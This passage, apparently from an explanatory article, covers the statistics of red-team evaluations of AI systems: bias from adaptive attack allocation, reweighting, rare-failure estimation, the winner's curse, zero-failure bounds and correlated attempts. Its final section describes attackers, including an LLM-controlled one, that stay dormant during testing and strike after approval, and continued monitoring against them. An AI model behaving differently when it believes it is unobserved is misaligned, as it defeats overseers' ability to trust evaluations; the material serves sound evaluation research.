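Success within five attempts is a legitimate quantity to estimate if the report names the scheduler, because the result depends on that scheduler. But the logs from such a run give misleading success rates for the individual attacks. An attack that comes second in the order runs only on requests where the first failed, and those tend to be harder. Suppose half the requests are easy, with a 60% chance of success for any attack, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Every attack then has a true success rate of 35%. In the logs, the attack that always goes first has an expected success rate of 35%, but an equally good attack that always goes second has one of only about 25%.

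### Recovering a rate from an adaptive run

The simplest repair is to set the category weights before testing and use them to average the categories' failure rates. In the example with failure rates of 2% and 20%, equal weights give an average of about 11%, even if two-thirds of the attempts were in one category. If the evaluator had planned 670 attempts in the weaker category and 330 in the other, the ordinary margin of error would be about 1.7 percentage points.

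When the number of attempts in each category depends on the results, the evaluator needs a confidence sequence for each category instead. The mixture bound, tuned for 500 attempts and with α divided between the two categories, gives margins of 6.3 and 9.1 points, so the margin for the equally weighted average is 7.7 points. Betting intervals would be narrower here.

An evaluator who recorded each category's propensity can reweight the successes instead. If the weaker category always had a 67% chance of being chosen, each success there counts as 0.5/0.67 ≈ 0.75, and each success in the other category counts as 0.5/0.33 ≈ 1.5. The expected average over all attempts is then 11%. As with systems, this requires a minimum propensity for every category and a total number of attempts fixed in advance. CART's initial sweep follows a set order, so it would need to be handled separately.

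All three repairs assume that each category has a constant success rate, which is reasonable if its attacks are random draws from a fixed collection. The assumption is not reasonable if the test writer learns, as CART's does, because later attempts in a category may be stronger than earlier ones. Time-uniform intervals can still cover the average success probability of the attempts the evaluator ran, but that average again describes the particular search.

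When an attacker learns from earlier attempts, the evaluator can separate searching from measuring. The red team searches however it likes, then fixes the attacks, or the mix of attacks, it wants to report and runs them on fresh requests. The ordinary confidence interval is then valid, as it is for a fresh test of a winning system, if the number of fresh attempts doesn't depend on their results.

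Some newer methods direct the budget toward failures and still estimate how likely those failures are. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts from a stated distribution and score the severity of each response. They keep the prompts with the most severe responses, generate variations whose responses are at least as severe, and repeat. If each round keeps the top 10%, each completed round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. Suppose that after two rounds, 30 of the current 100 prompts produce responses severe enough to count as failures. The estimated failure probability is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%. At that rate, random sampling would take about 330 prompts on average to find one failure.

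Eshra and colleagues applied this to runaway response length and repetition, using as few as 200 tests. The method needs a graded measure of severity, since pass-or-fail results wouldn't show which prompts were close to failing. The probability refers to an artificial prompt distribution, and they warn against treating it as the behavior's frequency in deployment. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea within a response, moving the sampling budget toward partial responses that seem likely to end in the failure.

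An adaptive rule can target uncertainty instead of failures. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many of 100 harmful requests a model refuses more than 95% of the time. Its rule repeats the request whose next result should most reduce the uncertainty about that count. At this threshold, the rule did no better than cycling through the requests in order, because nearly all of them had high refusal rates that needed many repeats to confirm. With a threshold of 80% or lower, it needed 54–84% fewer runs.

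Kher and colleagues warn that if such a rule runs separately on two systems, part of the difference between their scores comes from the allocation. They instead choose each request based on its value for evaluating both systems, then run both systems on it. In a simulation with a small budget, this method picked the better system 84% of the time, compared with 73% for cycling through the requests.

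No study appears to have measured how often intervals contain the true rates when a red team allocates attempts adaptively among several systems. In the nearest check, by Kher and colleagues, 90% credible intervals covered the true value in 98–100% of runs, but the data were answers scored by a language model, not attacks. Bandit simulations such as those by Hadad and colleagues support the repairs in principle, but they assume each option's success rate stays constant. Until someone tests the intervals with an attacker that learns, a fresh measurement is the safest choice.

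### The strongest attack found

The winner's curse applies to attacks as much as to systems. Suppose a red team tries 30 attacks on 20 separate random requests each, and every attack has a true success rate of 20%. The attack with the highest observed success rate will average about 40%, twice its true rate.

*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) uses the search-then-measure approach to avoid this overstatement. The automated search scores its candidates on 20 items, and the evaluators then run the most successful candidate from each branch on 60 fresh items. If the true rate is 20%, the ordinary margin of error on those 60 items is still about 10 points.

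The fresh score applies only to the attack that the red team selected, and another attack in the set may be stronger. To put an upper limit on the highest success rate in the set, the red team needs simultaneous intervals for every attack in it. These intervals don't apply to attacks outside the set.

### What zero failures means

If a system's failure rate is p, it survives n independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit after zero failures is the p for which this probability is 5%. Since ln 20 ≈ 3, the limit is approximately

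3/n.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits this rule to a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. With no failures in 520 attempts, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

The limit applies only to the mix of attacks that the red team ran. Suppose 348 of the 520 attempts were in one category and 172 in another. The 0.57% limit is for an average with those weights. With equal weights, the failure rate could be as high as 0.86%, because all the failures might be in the smaller category, which has a limit of 1.7%. A category with no attempts has no limit. In the CART run, ten categories averaged about four tests each. A category that passed all four could still have a failure rate of up to 53%.

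Similar attempts also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Kaur gives the standard approximation, in which the effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of related prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 274 independent ones.

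In an adaptive campaign, each attempt builds on the last, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. If five separate campaigns of 100 attempts each all fail, they show with 95% confidence that a new campaign of the same kind would succeed less than 45% of the time. They don't give a limit of 3/500 = 0.6% per attempt.

A few campaigns can still be strong evidence if the red team knows how well they distinguish unsafe systems from acceptable ones. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign then reduces the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, the factor is only 1.5. To estimate the 90% figure, the red team has to run the campaign against a reference system known to have the failure. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost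 never report the result.

### Attackers who wait until testing is over

Even a valid limit describes the system only under the conditions of the test. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker who can interfere with a deployed system but does nothing until the evaluator approves it. The test results are the same as those of a system that nobody is attacking, so no statistical method can detect the attacker.

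Suppose approval permits H further tasks without inspection. Let c be the probability that the evaluator approves an unattacked system, p its normal failure rate, and v its failure rate under attack. The attacker can then cause an expected

H · c · (v − p)

extra failures. With 100 tasks, a 95% chance of approval, and failure rates of 0% normally and 50% under attack, that is 47.5 extra failures. A stricter test doesn't lower this number unless it also approves fewer unattacked systems. The statistical guarantee isn't wrong, since it concerns failure rates during the assessment, but it says nothing about a change afterward.

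Singh tested this with simulated banking tasks for an AI agent. The attacker stayed inactive during 48 assessments, and the agent won approval in all of them. Singh then ran four more tasks from each assessment's history, once with the attacker active and once without. There were 96 security violations in the 192 tasks with the attacker and none in 191 of the 192 tasks without it; the remaining task timed out. If the timeout is counted as a violation, the attacker caused 1.98 extra violations per four tasks, with a 95% interval from 1.67 to 2.29.

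Keeping the moment of approval secret gives only partial protection. In another experiment, a language model controlled the attack and received hints, correct 80% of the time, about whether testing was still in progress. On average, it estimated the probability that testing was over at 7% during testing and 74% afterward, and it mostly attacked when its estimate was high.

Continued monitoring is more effective. Singh's monitor is an e-process that keeps running after approval and permanently shuts the agent down when the evidence of an elevated failure rate is strong enough. In deployments of up to 24 tasks, it reduced violations from 12.0 to 3.8 on average, even though the attacker knew its rule and could see its current value. It raised no alarm in 48 deployments without an attack. Part of the reduction came from the agent doing less work, since it completed about 12 tasks on average before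 the deployment ended or the monitor shut it down. The violation rate per task also fell, from 50% to about 31%. The monitor can't undo the violations that lead to an alarm, so it gives little protection where a single failure would be catastrophic.
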